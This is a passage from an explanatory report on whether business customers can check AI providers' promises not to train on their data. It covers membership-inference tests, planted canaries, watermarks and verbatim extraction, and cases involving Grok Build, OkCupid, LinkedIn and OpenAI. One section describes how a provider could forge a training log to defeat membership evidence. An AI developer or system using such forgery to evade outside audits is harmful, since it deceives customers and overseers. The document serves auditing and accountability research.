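Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, built the comparison that outsiders lack. They used OLMo 2 1B, an open model with one billion parameters. Its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has published the training data and enough detail to reconstruct the order in which it was used. The researchers matched documents in pairs by source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one from each pair. They then repeated a 50-billion-token stage of the model's training with the chosen documents inserted. The institute's own version had gone through the same stage without them, so it showed how the model would have behaved if it had not been trained on those documents.

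Training on a document once did leave a trace. In 85% of 4,832 pairs of documents new to the model, the inserted document became easier to predict relative to its partner. But documents vary so much that this trace rarely showed whether a particular document had been inserted. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the documents left out, the main test detected only 3.8% of those inserted, even with the ideal comparison model, and a refined version detected 8.8%. Tests that used no comparison model, the only ones most customers could run, detected at most 1.6%.

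Suppose any provider that broke its promise had trained on the supply contract once. A positive result from the 3.8% test would then raise the purchasing manager's estimate of a broken promise from 5% to about 17%. A negative result would lower it to 4.9%, the same as a bare denial would.

The researchers also found that the model got better at predicting documents it had never read. On scientific papers, this general improvement was almost twice as large as the additional gain from having read a particular paper. A model lawfully trained on many other companies' supply contracts might likewise predict the manufacturer's contract unusually well without having read it.

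Documents are much easier to detect when they are repeated in the training data. At a 1% false positive rate, testing caught 6% of scientific papers inserted once, 14% of those inserted twice, 41% of those inserted four times and 79% of those inserted eight times, though the repeated groups were small. Testing many documents together also helps. One test paired documents from a collection with matched documents that the model had not read. With the ideal comparison model, 13 pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting training on the collection, at a 5% false positive rate. With only an earlier published version of the model for comparison, the test needed 87 pairs.

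The manufacturer could write several hundred pairs of similar contracts, toss a coin for each pair, and send only the contract the coin picks through its business account. If the provider didn't train on them, the model's loss would be lower on the contract sent in about half the pairs. If it were lower in 65 out of 100 pairs, the probability of getting at least that many by chance would be about 0.2%. But without a good comparison model, training might raise the share only a few percentage points above half, so the test could need hundreds or thousands of pairs.

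Membership tests don't seem to work much better on larger models. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) ran 18 of these tests on versions of OLMo 2 with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. They scored each test by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random training text above a random text from outside the training data, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test. The best tests averaged 0.68, and the average across the main group of tests rose only from 0.60 to 0.61 between the 13-billion and 32-billion versions. On real conversations between people and chatbots, the material closest to a business customer's, the tests averaged 0.60 for one set and 0.50 for another. They did far better on maths exercises, where the more effective tests reached 0.90 on one set. When Shi and colleagues chose the training texts for comparison less carefully, one test's score changed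 by as much as 0.42.

Even one of the most powerful tests known gives weak results. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 comparison models to run it on models of up to a billion parameters. Under realistic training conditions, the test's AUC stayed below 0.7, and it was 0.55 for the largest model. It reached 0.80 only when a model was trained on the same data ten times. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that the same test's positive results are also less accurate when developers use standard methods to stop a model from fitting its training examples too closely.

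However, most of these experiments concern the early stages of training, when developers train a model on enormous amounts of text. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) predicts that tests based on loss get closer to random guessing as the dataset grows. Fine-tuning, in which developers refine an existing model, uses much less data and often repeats it. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes fine-tuned models as significantly more vulnerable to such tests for that reason. Business conversations would be most useful for fine-tuning, so a customer's chances of detecting them may be better than in the early-training experiments, though the false positive rate would still be unknown.

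### Proof by random canary

Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of test as sound evidence of training. The most useful one for a business customer uses a canary, a unique random string planted in the data. If the string later appears in a model, that shows the data was used to train it.

The manufacturer could generate 1,000 random strings of twelve letters and digits and draw one at random. It would put that string into an invented supply contract as an order reference, send the contract only through its business account, and keep the other 999 strings private. To convince others later, it should leave the list and a record of the draw with an outside lawyer. When the provider releases a new model, the manufacturer would put each of the 1,000 strings in turn into the same sentence, measure the model's loss on the string, and rank the strings from lowest loss to highest.

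Some string always comes first, perhaps because it resembles a common part number. But if the model never learned from the contract, its ranking has no connection with the draw, so the chance that the manufacturer drew the top string is 1 in 1,000. In general, the probability that a canary drawn from N candidates ranks in the top k by luck is at most k/N. This gives the false positive rate without the need to train another model. If the manufacturer draws a second canary from a separate list, the chance that both come first by luck is 1 in a million.

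The table applies this to the purchasing manager who starts from an estimate of 5%. The first column of percentages is invented and deliberately pessimistic.

| What the manager learns | Chance of this if the provider broke the promise | Chance of this if the provider kept it | Estimate of a breach, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One canary ranks first | 5% | 0.1% | 72% |
| One canary does not rank first | 95% | 99.9% | 4.8% |
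| Two canaries both rank first | 1% | 0.0001% | 99.8% |

Because the test so rarely comes back positive by luck, a positive result can be nearly conclusive evidence of a breach, even if the test would miss 99% of breaches. The manager learns almost nothing from a negative result, since such a test would usually miss a breach.

The calculation is only valid if the manufacturer counts every attempt. If it tried the same canary on 20 models and reported only the best result, the chance of the canary ranking first by luck could rise to about 2%. If 1,000 customers each ran one such test, about one of them would probably get a false alarm and might publish it. Longer lists solve this problem, and the extra strings are easy to generate.

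A hit would show that the model had trained on the string, but the manufacturer would still have to rule out other ways the string could have reached the training data, such as an employee's feedback, an opt-in or its software vendor. A hit on a canary that has passed through only one account, with no feedback and no connected tools, has far fewer possible explanations.

Canaries are easier for a business to use than for a newspaper or novelist, because its documents are private. A published string might be copied to other websites, and the model could learn it from one of those instead of from the source being tested. Only the business and its provider should ever see a string planted in an invented contract.

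### Watermarks and verbatim copies

A watermark spreads the random signal across ordinary wording. Software uses a secret random key to divide the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list, then picks green words more often when generating text. Readers don't notice, but a model trained on enough of this text will also tend to use green words more often. In an illustrative example from Zhang and colleagues, a passage has 28 green tokens where ordinary writing would have about 9, and the probability of this happening by chance is about 7 in 100 trillion.

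Researchers have reported that a watermark remains detectable when it covers as little as 5% of the training text. A single customer's share would be much smaller, since its conversations might make up a thousandth of a dataset or far less. Watermarking would better suit a large group of customers, or a software vendor that generates documents for many clients. It would also mean letting software choose between synonyms, which few lawyers would accept in a contract.

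The remaining method is to make the model reproduce the text. The manufacturer could enter the opening of its contract and see whether the model continues with the rest. A long, exact continuation is strong evidence if the text could plausibly have continued in many other ways. A standard liability clause would prove little, but a table of 40 negotiated prices would be very hard to explain by chance. The prompt must not contain the answer, and the tester has to limit the number of prompts because each one adds another chance of a lucky match.

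Such copies can be rare even when a membership test works. Hayes and colleagues examined the 1,000 texts that their test ranked as most likely to be in one model's training data, and 713 were in it. They could not extract any of the 713 with meaningful probability. They estimated that a tester would need about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of extracting the most exposed one. A chatbot's failure to recite a customer's contract is therefore very weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on it.

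### Why a clean result says little

A provider could remove a canary before training and still train on the rest of the contract. Developers filter out text that looks like gibberish, as a random string does. OpenAI's tool for masking personal details might also misclassify a canary written as an order reference as an account number.

A canary that does reach the training data may still leave no measurable trace. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning experiments in which researchers at OpenAI studied this. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, to sort bank customers' questions, and added secret four-digit codes to the training examples. They then ranked each code against all 10,000 possibilities and converted the rank to a score. A code ranked first scores 13.3, while guessing typically gives a score of about 1.

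When the code appeared only in the model's answer, the typical code ranked first after 16 repetitions. When the prompt also contained the code, the typical score was still below 1.2 after 64 repetitions. This kind of training counts the loss only on the answer, so the model learned to lower the loss by copying whatever code was in the prompt. It learned almost nothing about which code belonged to which customer.

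An employee who asks for a summary of the manufacturer's contract puts the whole text, including the canary, into the prompt. If the provider fine-tuned a model on the exchange in this way, the canary might be undetectable even after dozens of repetitions. The manufacturer could encode its string, for example as binary digits, and ask for a translation. In tests with encoded strings, Schwarzschild and colleagues generally found traces of intermediate strength. But a customer doesn't know how a provider would train on its conversations, so it can't tell which canary design would work.

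A code's score also depends on when it appears in training, which the customer can't control. In the same experiments, codes that appeared eight times near the start of training had a typical score of 3.7, while those that appeared eight times near the end reached first place. Those runs used a constant learning rate, which is the setting that determines how much each example changes the weights. When the rate declined during training, as it does in many training runs, the pattern reversed, and late codes scored only 1.3. Adding other, more frequently repeated canaries to the dataset could also raise the score of a rare one. A company could therefore find no trace of its own canaries and wrongly conclude that the model contains no traces of its customers' data.

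The provider might also use the contract without training a model to reproduce its words. It could ask a model to write practice exercises based on the contract, or use customers' ratings to decide which kinds of answers to encourage. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for answers that score well, often according to a second model trained on people's ratings. *Behavioral Canaries* (Chen, Yuan and Kairouz, 2026) simulated providers that secretly included customers' documents in this process. Tests using ordinary random strings identified these providers' models little better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.54.

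The three researchers, who work at Google, therefore tried to plant a habit in the model instead of a string. They put a rare marker in some documents and gave better ratings to answers that contained an odd signature. If a provider trained on the documents along with the ratings, the marker should later make the model more likely to produce the signature. In one set of experiments, with 50 models that had trained on the documents and 50 that had not, the test detected 67% of those that had, at a false positive rate of 10%. The models were small, with about two billion parameters or fewer, and the planted examples made up 1% of the training data. Below 0.1%, the signal disappeared. At the dataset sizes that Chen and colleagues cite, 1% would be roughly 300 to 1,400 conversations, all of which would have to pass the provider's filters.

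This method also depends on ratings, which is a problem for a business customer because the training exclusion makes an exception for feedback. The manufacturer might spend months rating answers and then find that its data had been used in a way those ratings permitted.

Many customers couldn't rank strings by loss, because that requires the model's token probabilities, which many APIs don't provide. Chen and colleagues note that OpenAI's and Google's interfaces provide some, but that availability varies between models and may shrink. Without token probabilities, a customer can ask the same question repeatedly and count the answers, but a string with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing would take millions of requests to measure. A provider might also have trained a model that customers can't query at all, such as an internal classifier or an experimental version.

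Canaries may still deter a deliberate breach. If 500 customers each planted one, and each canary had an independent 1% chance of exposing the breach, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 99%. The true figure would be lower, because a single filter that removed random strings could defeat all 500. But a company planning a breach could not be sure its filter had caught every canary design, and one convincing detection could be enough to expose the company.

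### Can a provider refute the result?

A provider accused on the basis of a membership test might offer its training log as evidence. Developers usually train a model in many small steps, each on a batch of examples, and a log can record every batch along with the weights before and after it. An inspector can repeat some of the steps and check that those batches produce the recorded weights. If none of the logged batches contains the supply contract, the provider appears to have proved that it didn't train on the contract.

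Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, showed how a provider could forge a training log that leaves out a disputed item. For each batch that contains the item, the provider tries a couple of hundred batches without it and picks the one that would change the weights in nearly the same way. A close substitute is often available because one item among a hundred usually has little influence. The forged log then shows how training on a dataset without the item could plausibly have produced almost the same model.

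Kong and colleagues tried this on small image models with at most 5.75 million parameters. Membership tests gave the same answers for the original and forged models for at least 98.8% of the training images in a set of handwritten digits, and for 87.8% in a set of small colour photographs. They concluded that a membership test would not stand up in court, because the model's owner could always raise reasonable doubt. A training log alone is also poor evidence for the owner, because the same method could produce a log that omits the contract even if the model was trained on it.

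But a strict inspector could catch the existing forgeries. Repeating a training step on different hardware gives slightly different weights because computers round numbers differently, so inspectors must allow for a small error. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured this error and found that the error from forged batches was often several orders of magnitude larger. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect this, showing that a forger is extremely unlikely to find a good substitute by random sampling unless someone has engineered the data for the purpose. Future forgers might do that, and Suliman and colleagues call for more research on whether they could.

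Canaries are also harder to explain away than ordinary documents. The forgery depends on finding other examples with a similar effect on the weights, and Kong and colleagues acknowledge that it fails for items unlike anything else in the dataset. A twelve-character random string is probably such an item. The provider would also have to explain why, out of a thousand possible strings, its model gives the highest probability to the one the customer drew, and it could not do so with a log of other batches.

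An honest provider has no equally simple way to show that it left a customer's data out of training. Its training log is weak evidence until an inspector has rerun a good sample of the steps and checked that the results match within a tight error limit, which requires access to the training data and suitable hardware. The inspector must also connect the log to the model that customers actually use and search the training batches for business customers' text, including rewritten versions. Some newer protocols would make the provider commit to its data during training, which would make forgery harder afterwards. Without such a commitment, a customer's test can show that a model was trained on its data, but a negative result doesn't prove the opposite, and neither does an unchecked log.

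## Cases in which a data promise was checked

Outsiders have sometimes checked a data promise without testing a model, by intercepting a program's traffic, suing the company or using a regulator's power to demand documents. Most of the well-documented cases concern consumer accounts, and none tested whether a company had kept data out of training as promised. But they show how long a false statement can stand and what it takes to expose one.

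| Case | Accounts concerned | The promise | Who checked, and how | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Build, 2026 | Consumer | A setting keeps the user's data out of training | A researcher intercepted the tool's traffic | With the setting off, the tool still uploaded whole code repositories. Nobody has shown that xAI trained on them |
| OkCupid and Clarifai, 2014 to 2026 | Consumer | OkCupid shares personal data only with certain kinds of company, or after offering an opt-out | A newspaper, then a federal regulator | Settlement without a fine or an admission |
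| LinkedIn, 2025 | Individual Premium subscriptions | LinkedIn uses personal data only to improve its services | A user's lawyers, by suing | The lawyers saw evidence and withdrew the suit |
| OpenAI preservation order, 2025 | Consumer, and some business plans | OpenAI erases deleted chats within 30 days unless the law requires otherwise | A court, in a copyright case | OpenAI had to keep the data |

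### Grok Build

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is now part of SpaceX and also goes by the name SpaceXAI. Its coding assistant, Grok Build, works on a programmer's repository, a folder that holds a program's code along with earlier versions of each file. Any cloud-based assistant has to send some code to the provider so that the model can read it. In July 2026 a pseudonymous researcher, cereblab (2026), in *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI*, examined how much Grok Build sent from an ordinary consumer account.

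The researcher routed Grok Build's traffic through a proxy, a program that decrypts and records each message before passing it on. Files in the test repositories contained unique markers, so any marker in the recorded traffic would identify the file it came from. In one test, the prompt told the assistant to reply "OK" and not to open any files. Grok Build still uploaded the whole repository, including its history, to storage that xAI ran on Google's cloud. The researcher rebuilt the repository from the recorded upload and found the marker from a file the assistant had no reason to open. A test with a second, unrelated repository had the same result.

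A further test used a repository containing about 12 GB of random files. About 192 KB went to the model, while 5.10 GiB (roughly 5.5 GB) went to storage before the researcher stopped recording. The storage uploads were some 27,800 times larger, so the model can't have needed them to answer. They continued after the account had reached its usage limit and the model had stopped responding.

The researcher then turned off a setting called "Improve the model", and Grok Build uploaded the whole repository anyway. The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, points out that this setting determines whether xAI trains on a user's data, while a separate control, which users could not see in the settings, determined whether the code left their machine. xAI may therefore have kept its promise about training. But a programmer who had opted out would be unlikely to guess that xAI was storing their entire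 codebase, including any passwords deleted from the current version but still in its history.

cereblab stated plainly that the recordings did not prove that xAI trained on the code, since interception doesn't show what happens to data after it leaves the customer's machine. The same limit applies to tools that pass the test. In the researcher's comparison, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex uploaded no repositories. They do send the files they open, though, and either company could add those files to a training dataset without changing the traffic at all. The manufacturer could use interception to find out whether a contract tool uploads its whole contracts folder when an employee asks about one draft. It could not find out in this way what happens to the draft.

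Interception can also miss data. The researcher first concluded that the largest uploads were failing, because a monitor watching one process on the computer had recorded less than 1 MB. But a different process was uploading the data and sending some of it straight to Google. The researcher retracted the conclusion after recording the traffic itself.

#### xAI's response

xAI stopped the uploads within about a day of the report's publication on July 12. According to The Hacker News, the researcher retested the same version six times on July 13 and saw no repository uploads. xAI had changed a setting on its own servers, so users did not need to install anything. It could presumably reverse the change just as quietly, since a later version still contained the upload code.

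The company also said that it never stored code from enterprise teams with zero data retention. This statement matters most to business customers, but nobody is known to have tested it. All the published recordings came from consumer logins. For consumers, xAI pointed to the "/privacy" command, which turns off storage and deletes code the tool has already uploaded. cereblab tested the command and found that it did not limit what the tool sent.

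Some of xAI's statements were hard to reconcile with the recordings. Willison (2026) reports in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source* that the company said it had respected users' choice whenever they disabled data upload. This may have been literally true, since a developer who posts as wetlink, replying to the original report, found that one line in a configuration file did block repository uploads. But few users would have known about that line, and the setting they were likely to try had no effect. wetlink's own records listed 339 queued uploads, some from a session in which the "repository" was the user's entire home directory.

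Musk promised that xAI would "completely and utterly" delete everything users had uploaded. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* notes that it is unclear how customers could verify this themselves. The Next Web's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI's cloud* adds that no independent audit has confirmed the deletion. Only xAI can check the deletion, whereas a user could check the claim that began the episode.

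On July 15 xAI published the tool's source code, about 845,000 lines. Willison found remnants of the upload feature in the code, which xAI appeared to have disabled. Anyone can now read what the tool is written to send, and a business could build its own copy from the code. But the release didn't include the code's history, so it doesn't show when xAI added the uploads or who approved them. It also doesn't cover the servers where any training would take place.

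xAI has not explained why it collected whole repositories. Musk said that keeping some data helps with debugging. Gergely, in *Grok's CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud*, an article in a newsletter for software engineers, replies that a repository's history is no use for debugging, though it could help to train a model. Even so, Gergely's own guess is that a few engineers wanted to make debugging easier. Either explanation fits the traffic.

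### OkCupid and Clarifai

Grok Build's uploads passed through its users' own computers, where anyone with the right skills could record them. When the evidence stays inside companies, the truth can take much longer to come out, as in an older case involving OkCupid, a dating site owned by Match Group, and Clarifai, which makes facial-recognition software. The main source is the *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices. The companies have neither admitted nor denied the complaint's allegations.

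In 2014, OkCupid's privacy policy allowed it to share personal data with service providers, business partners and related companies, or when the law required it. OkCupid promised to inform users of any other sharing and let them opt out. That September, Clarifai's chief executive emailed one of OkCupid's founders to ask for photos. OkCupid gave Clarifai access to nearly three million of them, along with users' locations and demographic details. Clarifai paid nothing and signed no agreement, and OkCupid set no limits on how Clarifai could use the data. OkCupid's president and its chief technology officer helped arrange the transfer.

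OkCupid gained nothing from transferring the photos to Clarifai, but the founders who made the decision had personally invested in the start-up. A customer who considered only the company's gains and losses would have judged the breach very unlikely.

According to the FTC, the companies then spent years concealing the transfer. When executives learned that The New York Times was preparing an article about it, they drafted a statement denying that they had given Clarifai any help. OkCupid also told users who asked that any suggestion it had released their information to Clarifai was "false". Customers could not have distinguished this denial from an honest one. The case shows that executives at an established company may put a specific falsehood in writing, and that it may not be disproved for years, though one case can't show how often companies lie in this way.

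The FTC opened its investigation after the newspaper's 2019 article, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026). Unlike a journalist, who relies on willing sources, the FTC can compel companies to produce documents and testimony. Even so, it did not announce a settlement until March 30, 2026, more than six years after the article and eleven and a half years after the transfer.

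The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), which the companies agreed to, bars them for 20 years from misrepresenting how they handle OkCupid users' data. They must file a sworn report after a year and keep records of privacy complaints. The FTC can now check their claims about OkCupid data by demanding further documents on 14 days' notice, interviewing willing employees, and posing as a customer. The order imposes no payment, because the FTC has no authority to fine companies for this kind of violation, and it doesn't require anyone to delete the photos or the models trained on them.

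Clarifai, which the FTC did not accuse of wrongdoing, certified to the agency on April 7 that it had deleted the photos, The Next Web reports. On April 16 it told the office of Lori Trahan, a member of Congress, that it had also deleted any models trained on them and had not shared the data with anyone else. These are Clarifai's own statements, and it did not say how long it had used the models. A user whose photo helped train one may therefore have had no remedy during the years it was in service.

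### LinkedIn

LinkedIn, the professional network that Microsoft owns, was accused of breaking a data promise, and its denial seems to have been true. LinkedIn had quietly begun using members' data for AI training by default, and it disclosed this in a September 2024 update to its privacy policy. It also added an opt-out setting, which did not affect training that had already taken place. On January 21, 2025, a user named Alessandro De La Torre sued on behalf of LinkedIn's Premium subscribers. The suit alleged that LinkedIn had promised to use their personal data only to improve its services, and had then given their private messages to other companies to train AI models.

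The LinkedIn suit resembled one a business customer might bring, since the plaintiffs were paying customers and part of their claim was for breach of contract, as Tech Monitor reported. They also sought $1,000 for each Premium user under a federal law on stored communications, according to ITPro's *LinkedIn lawsuit over AI model training withdrawn*. With millions of Premium users, the total could have reached billions of dollars.

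De La Torre withdrew the suit nine days later. Sarah Wight, a LinkedIn lawyer, wrote of the alleged sharing, "We never did that." That denial alone would be as weak as evidence as OkCupid's, but Stempel (2025), reporting for Reuters, also quotes De La Torre's lawyer, Eli Wade-Scott, who said that LinkedIn "has shown us evidence" that it had not used the private messages in this way.

That is far better evidence than a denial, because a law firm with a chance at a multibillion-dollar claim had a strong reason to look for flaws in what LinkedIn showed it. The firm might have dropped the suit anyway if the claim had looked weak or too expensive to pursue, but then it would have had no need to reassure LinkedIn's users. The withdrawal was also "without prejudice", so De La Torre kept the right to sue again.

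Neither side has said publicly what the evidence was. It could have been a technical record of what went into the training data, or something much weaker, such as an engineer's sworn statement. Nine days would be very little time for an outside expert to trace a training pipeline. Wade-Scott's remark covers only private messages, so it doesn't suggest that LinkedIn left members' other data out of training.

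A company can't easily prove that it did not train on something, but LinkedIn apparently persuaded an opponent within days. It probably helped that the accusation covered only one kind of data and one kind of transfer. The opponent accused LinkedIn of giving users' private messages to outside companies, so LinkedIn could look for any route by which the messages might have left. The manufacturer would do well to be equally specific and ask about one account over a few months.

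### The order to preserve ChatGPT conversations

A company can also fail to keep a promise about data without deceiving anyone. In 2023 The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement, and other news publishers have brought related claims. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's output logs, which might show the chatbot reproducing their articles. OpenAI was routinely erasing some of those logs because it promises users that it will remove deleted chats from its systems within 30 days.

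On May 13, 2025, Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to keep all output log data that it would otherwise delete. Wang's *Order* (2025) applied even where a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it. At a hearing in January, Wang had imagined a user who got around The New York Times's paywall with ChatGPT, heard about the newspaper's lawsuit against OpenAI and asked the company to delete the chats. If such users were more likely than others to delete their chats, the surviving logs would understate the infringement.

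In a letter to the court the next day, OpenAI (2025) argued that the order forced it to disregard its legal and contractual commitments to hundreds of millions of people, as well as to businesses, schools and governments. In a further *Order* (2025) of May 16, Wang refused to reconsider but acknowledged that OpenAI might have contractual obligations to its users. The district judge, Sidney Stein, left the order in place on June 26, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reported.

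OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) lists what the order covered and what it exempted. These two groups did not correspond exactly to consumers and businesses.

| Covered by the order | Spared |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | ChatGPT Enterprise |
| ChatGPT Team, a plan for smaller organisations | ChatGPT Edu |
| The API, for customers without zero data retention | The API with zero data retention |

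If the manufacturer had bought ChatGPT Team, or built its own tool on the ordinary API, OpenAI would have had to keep the supply contract past the usual 30 days. Only ChatGPT Enterprise, a more expensive plan, or a zero data retention arrangement would have prevented this. Wang confirmed the Enterprise exemption at a hearing on May 27. Customers with zero data retention needed no exemption, because OpenAI had stored nothing that it could preserve.

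The obligation to save new data ended on September 26, 2025, after about four and a half months, under a settlement of the dispute that the court approved in October. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) let OpenAI delete saved data from Europe's single market, Switzerland and the UK, but required it to keep the rest, which was most of what it had saved. OpenAI also agreed to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to nearly 90 web domains that the publishers had named. If a user in New York deleted a chat in June 2025, OpenAI could therefore still have it long after the order ended.

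OpenAI did not break its promise, since its retention terms make an exception for legal requirements. It said that the order did not change its training policies, that it kept the preserved data in a separate system, and that only a small, audited legal and security team could access it. No outsider has published a check of those statements. OpenAI would normally have deleted the data within weeks, so the order meant that customers had to trust the training exclusion for several more months.

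#### What the lawsuit allowed outsiders to see

The same lawsuit has given outsiders unusual access to OpenAI's records. eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs* reports that Wang ordered the company to give the publishers 20 million chat logs with identifying details removed. The logs are consumer conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, according to the law firm Anderson Kill's newsletter *OpenAI's Discovery Dispute* (2025). The publishers are searching them for their own articles and have no reason to check whether OpenAI trained on business customers' data.

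In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for obstructing this process. The New York Times' *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI July 9 2026* (2026) alleges that OpenAI made billions of conversations impossible to search by deleting or compressing them. It also alleges that the company hid its ability to search its training data and logs for the publishers' work. The publishers say they learned of this ability only when they questioned an OpenAI witness, Vincent Monaco, for a second time, according to *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (2026) on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI lawsuits. The court had ordered the second session because Monaco was unprepared for the first. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false", according to World IP Review's *NYT accuses OpenAI of lying and destroying evidence*.

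Some of the country's best-funded publishers, with a judge's help, have spent more than two years arguing with OpenAI over what they may search and how. A customer paying $20,000 a year could not afford that. But if the publishers are right, at least one lab can search its training data for particular text. A business could then ask its provider to search for a few distinctive passages from the business's documents. This would be much cheaper than a full audit, but the business would have to trust the provider to report the result honestly.

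Another dispute concerns who reads ChatGPT conversations. On September 14, 2026, Cox (2026) reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'* that leaked internal documents show people reading ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that the prompts can include sensitive personal information. Later that month, two users filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled them about their privacy because outside companies' staff review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. This is only an allegation so far, and OpenAI's policies do disclose some human review. The case may therefore depend on whether ordinary users could have understood from those policies how much review takes place and who does it.

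### How US law treats a broken data promise

The FTC brought the OkCupid case under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A company violates it by misrepresenting something that matters to customers, or by leaving out a fact they would need. Breaking a promise about data can be deception even if no statute required the company to make the promise.

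In 2024 the FTC published two statements that apply this rule to AI. One concerns companies that host models and sell access to them, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. The FTC says these companies must keep their promises, including any promise not to secretly use customer data to train or update models, whether "directly or through workarounds". A workaround could include training on practice exercises that a model had written from customers' documents. Companies must keep these promises wherever they made them, including in advertising and on online marketplaces.

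In the statement, the FTC also counts enterprise users among those whose privacy is at risk. It warns that a provider that takes business customers' competitively significant information may be competing unfairly as well as deceiving them. That could help protect the manufacturer's prices, which European data protection law doesn't cover. The FTC also notes that a provider might use metadata about a customer's API traffic to infer how large the customer's business is and how fast it is growing.

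The other statement is about companies that change their terms. The FTC considers that a company may be acting unfairly or deceptively if it collects data under one promise and then quietly rewrites its policy to allow training on that data. The principle is about twenty years old. The agency used it against Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading programme, after the company changed its privacy policy to allow it to share customers' data. In 2023 the agency made a similar allegation against a genetic testing company. A provider that openly announced new terms for new conversations would face much less legal risk, so the rule mainly protects data a business has already sent.

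Both statements are blog posts by FTC staff, not binding rules, and the agency's leadership has since changed. But the posts are still on the FTC's website. The OkCupid case, the first Section 5 privacy case since Andrew Ferguson became chair, rests on the same principle that a company must keep its published promises. Nobody seems to have tested that principle in court against an AI lab's promise to its business customers.

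Remedies range from very mild to severe. In some earlier cases, the FTC has required companies to delete models and algorithms developed with unlawfully obtained data, and it cites its 2023 action against Amazon over children's voice recordings as an example. A lab that had to withdraw a flagship model for this reason could lose far more than it would owe under contracts that cap damages at a year's fees. But the OkCupid order did not require any such deletion, perhaps because the models belonged to Clarifai, which was not a defendant.

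Deletion would also require someone to find out which models were trained on the data, which is the hardest fact for an outsider to establish. The FTC can demand the records, but it needs a reason to start looking, such as the newspaper article in the OkCupid case.

### The absence of a known breach

None of these cases shows a leading AI lab training on data that its commercial terms excluded. The closest is Jason Calacanis's unproven claim that Anthropic used Cursor's data. No court or regulator is widely known to have found such a breach.

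Customers would expect to see this clean record if the labs had kept their promise, but also if a lab had broken it and nobody had noticed. How strongly the record supports the first explanation depends on how likely a breach is to become public. If each breach independently has a 10% chance of becoming public within a few years, the chance that none does is 0.9 raised to the power of the number of breaches.

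| Breaches that took place | Chance that none is known, if each has a 10% chance of exposure | Chance that none is known, if each has a 2% chance of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 98% |
| 10 | 35% | 82% |
| 30 | 4% | 55% |

These percentages for the chance that a breach is exposed are invented. If the chance were 10%, the record would make it hard to believe that breaches are common across the industry, but it would be very weak evidence against one or two. If the chance were 2%, even 30 breaches would probably all have stayed hidden.

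The known cases also give a misleading picture of how breaches are discovered, because they left evidence that outsiders could find. Grok Build sent its uploads from users' own computers, and programmers detected them with free software. OkCupid's transfer involved a second company, and the story eventually reached a newspaper. If a lab copied business conversations into a training dataset, it would create no extra traffic on the customer's network and need no outside partner, and no similar software would let programmers watch the dataset being assembled.

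The large AI labs, though, face more scrutiny than a dating site did in 2014. Journalists compete for leaks about them, and publishers' lawyers are questioning their staff under oath about training data. This scrutiny should make a broken promise more likely to be exposed, at least if the company broke it deliberately.

Exposure also takes time. About five years passed between OkCupid's transfer and the newspaper article. If a lab had trained on business data in 2024 and the case followed OkCupid's timeline, customers would read about it in 2029 and a settlement would follow around late 2035.

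## Technical designs that leave less to trust

Several technical designs aim to delete a customer's text, such as a supply contract, so that the provider can't train on it later. Others aim to let outsiders inspect the software that handles the text. Unlike a lawsuit or a regulator's investigation, these designs can protect a customer before anyone suspects a breach.

### Zero data retention

The simplest design is zero data retention (ZDR), under which the provider doesn't store a prompt or answer once it has replied. Providers offer it only to customers they approve, and with exceptions. Anthropic may still store text to comply with the law or to combat misuse, and it keeps the results of its safety classifiers. At OpenAI, ZDR overrides a developer's request to store a conversation, but some features that don't support ZDR may still save data. OpenAI also reserves the right to override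 ZDR for specific models after giving written notice, according to a guide for life-science companies by the consultancy IntuitionLabs.

Zero data retention (ZDR) is also a promise that customers can't check directly, but it is much harder to break by accident. When a provider stores conversations for 30 days, one wrong label or careless search can put a manufacturer's contract into a training dataset. Under ZDR there is normally no log to search, so someone would have to capture the text while the model was processing it.

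Suppose that four-fifths of the purchasing manager's 5% estimate of a breach comes from possible accidents with stored logs, and that ZDR prevents nine in ten of those accidents. The estimate falls to 1.4%, below the 2.1% that followed a clean audit in the earlier example. These inputs are invented too, but they illustrate why storing less data can lower the estimate more than a clean audit does.

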